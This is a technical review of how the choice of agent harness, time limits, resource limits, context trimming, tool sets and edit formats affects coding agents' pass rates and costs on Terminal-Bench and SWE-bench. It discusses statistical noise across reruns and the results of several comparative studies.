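On TerminalWorld, Chu and colleagues found that Terminus 2 scored 4.5 points higher than Claude Code, a gap of nine tasks out of 200. By the same arithmetic, a 13% flip rate gives a 95% interval from Claude Code being half a point ahead to Terminus 2 being 9.5 points ahead. The gap would be significant only if the two runs disagreed on 17 tasks or fewer, a flip rate of at most 8.5%. Without reruns, we don't know whether a flip rate that low is realistic for these tasks.

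### Why repeated attempts aren't independent evidence

A Terminal-Bench leaderboard score is based on 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks, which should not be treated like attempts at 445 different tasks. Suppose one harness has a tool for an obscure file format and therefore always passes a task that the other always fails. Fifty attempts at that task would give fifty wins but almost no evidence about other tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used such a design, running each pairing 52 times on a single task, which is useful for studying random variation but not for ranking agents in general.

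Two kinds of chance affect the comparison: which way each attempt happens to go, and which tasks happen to be in the test set. With k attempts per task in each harness, Miller's formula becomes

standard error of the difference = √((v + r / k) / n)

Here r is the average flip rate for a rerun, and v measures how much the harness's true effect varies from task to task. More attempts reduce only the part that contains r.

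Suppose r is 13% and v is 3%. On 89 tasks, the smallest detectable difference is about 12 points with one attempt per task, 7 points with five, and 5 points even with unlimited attempts. With five attempts per task, treating the 445 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points instead of the correct 2.5.

Repeated runs are still worthwhile because they reduce the noise from randomness in a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions when people compare two models on the same questions. Repeats should help harness comparisons at least as much, because the same tasks are probably hard for a model in either harness.

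Someone who cares only about these 89 tasks can ignore v. Wang points out that Terminal-Bench's own confidence intervals leave it out, since they include the variation between reruns but not the variation from the choice of tasks. The leaderboard's margins of error of two to three points therefore make the native assistants' leads look more certain than they are for other terminal work.

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes HarnessTax, a study that also repeated its attempts. Researchers at Berkeley and Arena ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi, with three attempts at each of 60 tasks. Pass rates differed by only a few points between harnesses, while costs differed much more. But even if the harness effect were the same on every task, a test of this size could only detect gaps of at least 7 or 8 points or so for any one model. The study supports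 the view that harnesses mostly change cost, but it doesn't rule out a moderate gain in pass rate.

### No difference found, or a small difference shown

When a test finds no significant difference, the harnesses may be nearly equal, or the test may be too small to detect a difference. To show that a difference is small, researchers choose a margin, such as five points in either direction, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. They usually use a 90% interval because this is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

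The table gives Liu and Han's results on the larger task set. A positive number means the first harness scored higher, and the 90% interval is in brackets.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
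| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

Eight of the twelve intervals lie within five points of zero, and the other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.9 to +1.2, even though Claude Code sends the model far more text at each step.

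With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the interval for the difference between Claude Code and OpenCode includes zero, so there is no clear difference, but the true gap could be as large as six points. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code may be ahead of mini-SWE-agent, though by less than four points, and that lead isn't significant once Liu and Han correct for the number of comparisons.

Liu and Han first set a margin of ten points and tightened it to five after running the larger set. It is better to fix the margin beforehand, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. But the change made their test stricter, and readers can compare the published intervals with any margin. Even five points may not be small, since a five-point gain would remove a quarter of the failures of an agent that passes 80% of tasks.

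### The two OpenCode exceptions

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set. The gap seems to come partly from a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed.

Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising the limit fourfold on 73 affected tasks. Successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits the explanation but isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

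With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode passed 27 of the 45 tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. OpenCode's lead is 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 23. On the larger set, it led by less than two points, and over both sets its lead is about three. The 14-point gap is the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard set, so part of it is probably due to chance.

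Another large gap disappeared when Liu and Han repeated the test. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed 26 hard tasks in the first run and OpenCode passed 21, an 11-point difference. In the second run, all three harnesses each passed 24.

OpenCode's results suggest that a harness's effect depends on the model. Averaged over all seven models on the hard set, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals exclude average differences above five points. But the gaps between OpenCode and the other harnesses varied across models more than expected by chance, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.019 before any correction for multiple tests. A harness that does well with one model may therefore be the wrong choice for another.

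### Cost differences compared with reruns

Liu and Han calculated costs from the tokens each attempt used and the model maker's list prices. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they used its predecessor's prices. In cells with two values, the first is from the first run and the second is from the rerun. Costs are in Chinese yuan, except for Opus 5.5, where they are in dollars.

| Model and task set | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest, per attempt | Highest ÷ lowest, per solved task |
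|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.97 / 1.06 | 1.81 / 2.09 | 3.2 / 4.0 | 3.15 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.41 / 1.63 | 4.13 / 3.20 | 2.86 / 2.42 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.39 | $0.39 | $0.42 | 1.08 | 1.14 |

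Costs also change between reruns. With HY4-Preview, OpenCode's cost per attempt fell by about a third from the first run to the second. Some of the smaller cost differences on the hard set, such as the factor of 1.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, may therefore be partly due to chance.

For GLM-5.3-Flash, the cost difference between harnesses is much larger than the difference between reruns. Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode in both runs, while no harness's cost changed by more than about 15% between runs. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could easily be luck. On the cost-share scale, spending accounts for about 91% of the change, so this comparison strongly supports the "mostly cost" view.

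The result was different for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set. OpenCode cost about 17% more per attempt than mini-SWE-agent but solved about 32% more tasks, so each solved task cost less. The difference in pass rate accounts for about 64% of the change. With the same model on the larger set, the choice of harness made little difference to either cost or pass rate. Switching harnesses can change cost far more than a rerun does, but only for some models.

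### Do these results carry over to terminal tasks?

In one small terminal test, Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B once in each of three harnesses on 53 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks whose reference solutions don't need the network. On the 50 tasks they could score in all three, mini-SWE-agent passed 19 and the other two passed 20 each. Between 10% and 26% of outcomes differed from one harness to another.

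No difference was found between the harnesses, but with 50 tasks and these flip rates, the true gap between two harnesses could still be about ten points in either direction. Without reruns, we also can't tell whether the harness changes flipped more outcomes than chance would.

Rerun noise is probably about as large on terminal tasks as on the hard code repairs. If the margins of two to three points on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard are 95% intervals, a rerun flips roughly 9% to 21% of outcomes. That range includes the 13% from the hard code repairs, so the detectable differences calculated above should be about right for terminal tasks.

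The bounds on harness differences are less likely to apply to Terminal-Bench 2.1, where timeouts are common. In Liu and Han's tests, none of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's attempts reached the time or step limit, so their results can't show how much a slow harness loses under a tight deadline.

DeepSeek's own tests of the same model also suggest that the best harness can differ between code repair and terminal work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 5.3 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode over three runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but OpenCode scored higher on both of Liu and Han's code-repair sets. The terminal gap is about 2.4 standard errors, assuming a 13% flip rate and counting only rerun noise. A real reversal is therefore plausible, but the evidence is moderate at best because this is one of many possible comparisons among eight harness configurations.

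## Does more time or a larger token budget close the gap?

Most published Terminal-Bench scores come from runs with the default time limits. Guo and colleagues note that official submissions to version 2.0 cannot change the limits on time, processor, memory or storage. Under these limits, an agent may score low because it is too slow rather than because it can't do the tasks.

Researchers can separate these explanations by rerunning both harnesses with much more time. If the weaker harness catches up, it was slower rather than less capable. If the gap remains when hardly any attempts run out of time, speed isn't the cause, and the harness may be changing what the model can solve.

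A fixed limit can turn a moderate difference in speed into a large difference in pass rate. Suppose a model can eventually solve 80% of tasks in either of two harnesses. Its solution times are spread evenly between zero and 30 minutes in the first harness, and each solution takes 50% longer in the second, so the times there run up to 45 minutes. The pass rates are 40% and about 27% with a 15-minute limit, but both are 80% with a 45-minute limit.

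### How Terminal-Bench 2.0 became 2.1

Extra time doesn't help if a task is broken. Before varying the limits, Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. One AI agent gathered evidence from the task's files, earlier attempts and public bug reports. A second labelled any fault and proposed a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the label. The benchmark's human maintainers decided which repairs to accept.

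They repaired 28 tasks, some of which had more than one fault. In sixteen, the instructions and tests disagreed. Twelve depended on software packages, websites or other outside resources that had changed since the release. Eight had problems with their environment, such as too little memory for a valid solution.

Buchanan and colleagues then compared 19 pairings of model and harness on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the typical gain was smaller. Their fitted line predicts that an agent scoring 60% on version 2.0 would score about 64.5% on version 2.1. The agents' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places.

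Most of the change came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or lower to above 50%, largely because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents rarely benefited from the repairs.

An earlier audit by Z.ai found that some task containers lacked procps, a standard package, and that Claude Code crashed without it. Z.ai reported that fixing the environments alone raised Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. In a harness comparison run before that fix, failures caused by the missing package would have counted against Claude Code.

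The repairs in version 2.1 changed the time limits on only four tasks. Where a limit was too tight, the maintainers generally allowed at least 1.5 times as long as the reference solution and the tests needed. But the reference solution is a finished script, so that limit may still be tight for an agent that has to work out what to do and recover from false starts.

This is one reason so many failures on version 2.1 are still timeouts. The shares given earlier for Claude Code and Gemini CLI don't isolate the harness's effect, because the two ran different models. Buchanan and colleagues also left out about 27% of the original attempts as infrastructure errors. If those errors were more common in one harness than another, the shares could change.

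### Up to 32 times as long

In their main test of the harness, Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI models in Codex and Terminus 2 with the standard limits and with limits up to 32 times as long, which turns a 15-minute limit into eight hours. Agents could stop as soon as they finished, and few attempts still ran out of time, except those by small open models.

| Model | Codex's lead at the standard limit | Codex's lead at the extended limit |
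|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 20 points | closed |
| GPT-5.4 mini | about 30 points | about 5 points |

For GPT-5.4 mini, extra time removed about five-sixths of the gap, which is the strongest evidence on terminal tasks that a very large difference in pass rate can come mainly from speed. An earlier summary of the study by Buchanan and colleagues describes the harness effect as limited by time rather than capability.

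The comparison is cleaner than most because both harnesses used the same reasoning effort. But that effort was very high, which probably made the time limit matter more. With less reasoning per turn, the gap at the standard limit might have been smaller.

Terminus 2's slowness probably comes from how it waits for commands to finish in its terminal session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that this waiting led to 2.7 times as many timeouts as mini-SWE-agent had at one high effort setting. Anthropic switched to mini-SWE-agent for its own Terminal-Bench scores, which the table shows beside the leaderboard's results for the same models.

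| Model | Terminus 2 | mini-SWE-agent | Native assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83% | 83.4% |

All three models score higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Terminus 2, and the native assistants' lead over a neutral harness all but disappears or disappears entirely. Some of their lead on the leaderboard may therefore come from weaknesses in Terminus 2. But the scores come from different organisations, whose runs may have differed in effort and memory. The leaderboard's maintainers got 81% for GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, two points below Anthropic's result with the same configuration.

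### What the remaining five points could mean

The gap that remained for GPT-5.4 mini, about four or five tasks out of 89, may be chance. Buchanan and colleagues don't say how many attempts per task the longer runs included. With one attempt per task and the 13% flip rate from the previous section, the 95% interval would run from a lead of about 2.5 points for Terminus 2 to a lead of about 12.5 points for Codex. With five attempts per task, and counting only rerun noise, the interval would be a Codex lead of about 1.6 to 8.4 points.

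If the gap is real, it could still come from a harness setting that extra time wouldn't fix. Terminus 2 normally summarises the conversation when fewer than 8,000 tokens of context remain. With two open models, Buchanan and colleagues saw the summary start too late to leave room for another turn, so they raised the threshold. They kept the default for the OpenAI models, whose turns rarely need that much space. A user could correct a fault like this without changing harness.

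The model might also solve the tasks it missed in Terminus 2 if it tried again, but an average gap of five points can't show whether it would.

The closed gap for GPT-5.4 has a similar limitation, since equal totals can hide differences in which tasks the model solved. Still, the result rules out the natural reading of the standard scores, that Terminus 2 prevents GPT-5.4 from solving a fifth of the benchmark.

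### Why speed still matters

Someone who needs a working fix in fifteen minutes can't use a harness that takes an hour, so the standard pass rate is more useful to them, provided the benchmark's time limit is close to their real deadline. The extended result is more useful to someone who leaves an agent running overnight. Terminal-Bench 2.0's limits reflect its contributors' own estimates, so they aren't tailored to either user.

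An agent may also keep working after reaching a correct state, as in Arjmandi's timed-out attempts that had already produced passing patches. In such cases, a better stopping rule would save time without improving the model's ability to solve the task.

On longer work, managing time becomes part of the task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks. The agents often take many correct steps but don't finish before the limit. The study treats its rankings as a measure of time efficiency as well as problem-solving ability.

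A single set of long runs can serve both kinds of user. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which tests agents on reasoning problems, rescored its attempts under 17 shorter time limits, counting a correct attempt as a failure if it finished too late. This shows how the harnesses would compare at each deadline without new calls to the model. Rescoring is less reliable when agents know the deadline, since they might have worked differently with less time.

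The time limit also makes the score depend on the speed of the model's server. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that an agent completes fewer turns when the server produces text slowly. *Mid-Harness* (2026) tripled the limits on its terminal tasks because its local servers were slower than commercial ones. A slow server lowers the score more for a harness that needs many turns, so two laboratories could measure different gaps between harnesses with the same model.

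A token budget avoids this problem, but it doesn't count the time Terminus 2 spends waiting for a command, because waiting uses no tokens. A harness that sends long instructions at every turn would also reach the limit sooner. METR limited tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed when it quadrupled Claude Code's budget.

With generous limits, inefficiency raises cost instead of lowering scores. Terminal-Bench reports that on version 4.0, which has eight-hour limits, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. This example compares models, but the same applies to harnesses. If a slow harness catches up by taking many more turns, part of the apparent capability gap becomes a cost gap.

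### When a larger budget doesn't close the gap

In April 2026, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview in Terminus 2 with four-hour limits, roughly four times the usual length, and the task repairs then available for version 2.1. The score rose from 82% to 92.1%, removing more than half of the failures. GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same conditions, so Mythos Preview's lead grew by about three points. Because Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limits together, the results don't show how much the extra time contributed. The gap between two systems still needn't shrink when both get more time.

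A larger budget can reverse a ranking. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) tested a harness for long research and engineering projects on four tasks from FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long engineering problems. The new harness trailed the strongest alternative on all four tasks at a quarter of the token budget but led on all four at the full budget. Anyone who stopped the test early would have picked the wrong harness for long projects, although four tasks are too few to show how common such reversals are.

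Extra time can also stop helping soon. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and fix unreported bugs in web applications. They gave three models 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes on the same 40 tasks and told them to keep working until the deadline. Pass rates rose between 20 and 40 minutes but not after that. When the prompt described the bug, five agents that had passed 35% to 51.5% of the full set passed about 96%. Most failures came from not finding the bug, and more time did little to help agents find it.

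Yao, Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna in five harnesses with all else held constant. Its pass rate ranged from 35.0% in Claude Code and Muse Code to 42.5% in Codex. In the main test, which had an eight-hour limit, Luna took only 16.5 minutes per task in Codex, so the limit probably doesn't explain the spread. Chance explains some of it. If 13% of outcomes flip between runs, the best and worst of five equally good harnesses would typically differ by about four points on 200 tasks. The remaining difference may reflect what each harness leads Luna to test, but it would take repeated runs to establish that.

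*Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows more directly that a harness can improve results in ways repeated attempts can't. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fifteen hard coding tasks under several token budgets, comparing independent attempts, where any success counted, with a loop that let the model revise its work after feedback. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80% of tasks and the loop solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 77.8% and the loop solved 93.3%. At 20,000 tokens, independent attempts had levelled off well below the loop, which solved nearly every task.

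So a harness with feedback can reach a higher maximum pass rate than one without. But every terminal harness already provides feedback, since even the simplest returns the output of each command. Adding a second agent to review the work made no clear difference to the pass rate at 20,000 tokens. The large gain came from having a feedback loop, and the extra orchestration mainly affected token use and how consistently the model succeeded.

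### Memory and processor limits

An agent can also fail because it runs out of memory, and the usual remedy of a longer time limit does not help once the computer has shut the program down. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes Anthropic's measurements of this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and tried six settings for memory and processor limits, from strict enforcement of each task's specification to no limit.

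| Limit, relative to the specification | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1×, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| 3× | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | about 6 points above baseline |

Up to three times the specification, extra resources mostly prevented crashes from brief spikes in memory use. Many of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, so the pass rate hardly moved. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, but the pass rate rose by almost four points because the extra memory allowed solutions that didn't fit before.

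The task bn-fit-modify requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a strict limit the installation can use it all up. A model that implements the mathematics using only Python's standard library can succeed in either case, so the memory limit affects which approaches succeed on the benchmark.

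Memory mattered less for code repair. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the usual memory raised the pass rate by only 1.54 percentage points.

Segato held the harness constant, so these results don't measure how harnesses differ in their memory needs. Those needs probably do differ, since Terminus 2 runs outside the task's container while most others run inside it and share its memory. A strict memory limit could therefore lower a large harness's score even if the model chose the same commands. Segato recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences below three points unless the setups match. The native harnesses for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both lead Terminus 2 by less than three points.

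### Coverage over many attempts

More time removes failures caused by slowness, but a model can also fail a solvable task through bad luck. Repeated attempts address this, and the number of attempts determines how much a complete failure means. If a model fails a task k times out of k, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success in one attempt is

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

After five failures, the chance of success on a single attempt could still be as high as 45%. That upper limit falls to 4.6% after 64 failures and 2.3% after 128. Codex's five failures on the tasks that StateM solved are therefore weak evidence that it couldn't solve them with more attempts.

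*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used up to 128 attempts per task to test whether an improved harness makes success more frequent or makes more tasks solvable. The study compared harnesses produced by Meta-Harness, the automated search described earlier, with their starting harnesses. None of the benchmarks uses a terminal. In LawBench, a model identifies criminal charges; in HotpotQA, it answers questions that require facts from several articles; and in AppWorld, an agent writes code that operates simulated apps.

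The table shows coverage, as a range where the researchers selected two improved harnesses. The last column shows coverage for the original harness with a larger model or, for AppWorld, with more reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Original harness | Improved harness | Stronger model or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| HotpotQA, hard questions | 128 | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
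| AppWorld, hard tasks | 128 | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

On LawBench, the improved harness raised the single-attempt pass rate by 25 points but coverage by only three. Most of the pass-rate gain came from tasks that the original harness already solved occasionally. The change in coverage was small because the improved harness solved seven new tasks but no longer solved four others.

On three other classification datasets, which the search hadn't used, the same harness had lower coverage after 64 attempts than the original harness, though it slightly raised the single-attempt pass rate on two of them. This may be because a more prescriptive harness makes attempts more alike, so they succeed or fail together.

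AppWorld is the best evidence here that a better harness can raise the limit on what an agent can solve. The improved harnesses solved about 6 to 10 percentage points more of the hard tasks, even though the original harness had 128 chances at each. AppWorld is also the closest of the three to terminal work, because the agent acts, sees the result and chooses its next action. However, the original harness solved at least as many tasks when reasoning effort was increased, so changing the harness wasn't the only way to get this gain.

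A harness can prevent a model from finding an answer, as a HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* shows. The original harness repeated the question in its second search and never found the article about the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The improved harness instead searched for his name, which the first search had returned. It found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Even many more retries would probably not have helped the original harness. In a terminal, however, the model normally chooses its own next search or command, so even a minimal harness is less likely to limit it in this way.

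Buchanan and colleagues plot coverage against time and tokens for six model-harness pairings, five in Terminus 2 and one in Claude Code. Small models such as Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B level off below the stronger ones even at the largest budget, which suggests limits in the models. But no model appears in both harnesses, so we can't tell from the curves whether changing the harness would raise that level. A direct test would give the same model ten or more attempts at each task in two harnesses, with time limits long enough that almost no attempts time out.

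## Which parts of a harness change outcomes

Claude Code and Terminus 2 differ in their tools, instructions, handling of long histories and rules for stopping, so a gap between their scores doesn't show which difference caused it. Studies that change one part at a time are more informative.

A part of the harness raises the capability ceiling only if it removes an obstacle that would otherwise make every attempt fail, not if it only makes occasional successes more frequent.

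### Where terminal attempts go wrong

In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues examined 1,794 attempts at 89 Terminal-Bench tasks by seven models in OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2. About two-thirds of the attempts failed. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failure, and two people reviewed them.

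The median failed attempt took 27 steps. The decisive error came at step 7, the agent was past recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. Reviewers identified these points in hindsight, so "past recovery" means only that the agent never recovered in that attempt.

The table gives the causes of these decisive errors. The remedies in the last column are plausible ones that Zhao and colleagues didn't test.

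| Cause | Share of failures | What a harness could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked assumption | 30.7% | Show the current folder and installed programs |
| Missing knowledge of a tool or subject | 24.0% | Supply documentation |
| Ignored or forgotten requirement | 14.9% | Repeat the requirements before the agent finishes |
| Reasonable strategy, badly carried out | 8.8% | Allow another attempt |
| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% | Repair the setup |
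| Misread output | 4.4% | Mark errors more clearly |
| Ignored contrary evidence | 4.1% | Point out repeated errors |
| Acting before checking | 3.7% | Require a check first |

In about 58% of failures, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the error. In one attempt, GPT-5 in Terminus 2 tried to move into a code repository, but the command failed silently. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder and didn't notice until step 23. A harness that printed the current folder after each command could have exposed the mistake immediately.

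In 71% of successful attempts, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successes and failures, but the agent responded in time to at least one signal in 92% of successes and only 37% of failures. This suggests that a harness could help by making the model act on errors, although harder tasks may also produce errors that are harder to interpret.

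### Context trimming and cut-off replies

When the conversation fills the context window, a harness must either shorten it or end the attempt. To shorten it, the harness can replace old command output with a short placeholder or have the model summarise earlier work. Either method reduces the text sent at each turn, but it can raise the total cost because attempts that would have ended early continue.

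Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose parts they could switch separately. They tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3, all open models, with one attempt per task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, trimming the context raised the average pass rate by 9.5 points with a 32,000-token window and by 2.8 points with a 128,000-token window. Between those two window sizes, the share of untrimmed attempts that overflowed fell from 61.0% to 12.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain from trimming fell from 35.7 points to 2.7.

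How a harness trims context can affect cost more than the pass rate. With a 32,000-token window, the largest Nemotron model passed 33.3% of terminal tasks at $1.97 per attempt with placeholders, and 38.2% at $0.74 with summaries. The difference in spending per attempt accounts for about 88% of the difference in cost per solved task. Without trimming, the model passed 28.1% at $0.26 per attempt, so trimming let it solve more tasks in a small window but raised the average cost per solved task.

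Using placeholders first and summaries only when necessary had the lowest average cost at every window size. Letting the model retrieve the original output did not raise the average pass rate, and most models almost never retrieved it.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested an even smaller window of 20,480 tokens on 169 code repairs. The basic version of the harness kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. Once the window was half full, the other version shortened older command outputs to their beginnings and ends, keeping the four newest in full. It also responded to repeated failures and blocked a few predictable command mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trimming.

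With this package, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 72 tasks, up from 43, and the average share of required tests it passed rose from 28% to 49%. Three other open models also solved more tasks, including Devstral, which solved 53, up from 22. Qwen's total input tokens more than doubled, and its input tokens per solved task rose by just over a quarter.

The gain disappeared with a 262,144-token window, where Qwen solved 102 tasks with the basic version and 101 with the package. The small window had reduced the basic version's total from 102 to 43, so the package recovered about half of the loss. This is a rough estimate because Lewis ran the tests for different window sizes at different times.

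These results show that trimming can raise the ceiling when a solution needs more text than the window can hold. In that case, extra time won't help, and retries will help only if the agent finds a shorter route. A larger window would also remove the obstacle. Neither study included repeated attempts, so neither measured the ceiling directly. Terminus 2 and most full harnesses already trim, so switching between them should bring much smaller gains than Lewis found.

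A limit on the length of each reply is a similar obstacle, as in Liu and Han's OpenCode tests. A harness can get around it by asking the model to continue, which takes another call.

### Shell commands or separate tools

Many harnesses provide separate typed tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each tool accepts specified arguments, such as a file name and the text to replace. These tools can help a model that struggles with shell syntax, and the harness can check each request. But their descriptions take up space in every call to the model, and a single shell command can combine several operations.

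Fan and colleagues compared a full set of tools with a shell alone, using a 128,000-token context window. The table gives pass rates, with the cost per attempt in brackets.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, shell only | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
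| Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models with good shell skills can work well with a shell alone, at much lower cost. The largest Nemotron model, for example, did at least as well without the other tools, and it cost 30% less on terminal tasks and less than half as much on code repair. It solved only five more terminal tasks with the shell alone, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

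Mistral is an exception to the simple rule that stronger models don't need extra tools. When it had only a shell, its pass rate fell 23 points on code repair, where about a third of its attempts ended without changing a file. On Terminal-Bench, its pass rate and cost both rose. The shell-only runs also used different instructions and lacked automatic checks on edited Python files, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

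The smallest Nemotron model kept calling file tools that the shell-only version of the harness didn't have, and 66% of its terminal attempts ended after such calls. More time would not have helped those attempts. Giving the model familiar tools solved the problem, although software that translated its calls into shell commands might work equally well.

Other studies find that letting a model write code can save money. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) tested six sets of tools with three models over 11,700 attempts. It reports that interfaces that run code performed similarly with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% lower token cost. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared Claude and Codex agents on computation and code repair. Restricting the agent to running code was cheaper in three of the four combinations of agent and task, significantly so in two. The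 exception was Claude on code repair, where the extra cost came mainly from tasks on which at least one attempt failed.

According to the same study, SWE-agent's special commands once raised its SWE-bench score by 10.7 points over a plain shell, while mini-SWE-agent now scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified with only a shell. Newer models are probably the main reason a shell is now enough, but the two figures come from different task sets and don't measure how much the benefit of special commands has shrunk.

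A company may still have a reason to avoid a shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that a shell lets an agent run arbitrary code, so it needs controls on execution and access, while a fixed set of tools limits the agent to actions the company has authorised.

### The format of file edits

A harness can ask the model to edit a file by rewriting all of it, by giving the old text and its replacement, or by writing a unified diff, which marks added and removed lines and gives their line numbers. Rewriting a long file uses many output tokens, but a shorter edit fails if the harness can't match it to the file.

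Models often have difficulty with line numbers, which unified diffs include. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) reports that search-and-replace generally outperformed unified diffs when models had to write edits, although some weak models almost never produced a valid search-and-replace edit. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) shows that search-and-replace can fail even when the intended edit is correct, because the search text may appear in more than one place, as it did in 11 of 97 examples. Unified diffs avoided this problem but used 17% to 64% more tokens.

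Harnesses can make some edits succeed that would otherwise fail. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that first looks for an exact match and then tries eight looser ones, such as ignoring indentation or extra spaces. Loose matching saves a turn but could change the wrong passage.

These studies measure valid edits and tokens, not solved terminal tasks. When an edit fails on a terminal task, the model normally gets an error message and can try again or rewrite the file from the shell. So the edit format is more likely to change cost than which tasks the model can solve, unless the model can't use the required format at all.

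### Planning

A written plan can keep a model from stopping too early or losing track of the task, but the harness has to resend it each turn. Fan and colleagues tested a tool that stores the plan and shows the model the latest version.

The smallest Nemotron model benefited most from planning, which raised its pass rate by 11.6 points on code repair and 4.5 points on terminal tasks, at higher cost. Without planning, 69% of its code-repair attempts ended before it edited anything, compared with 28% with planning.

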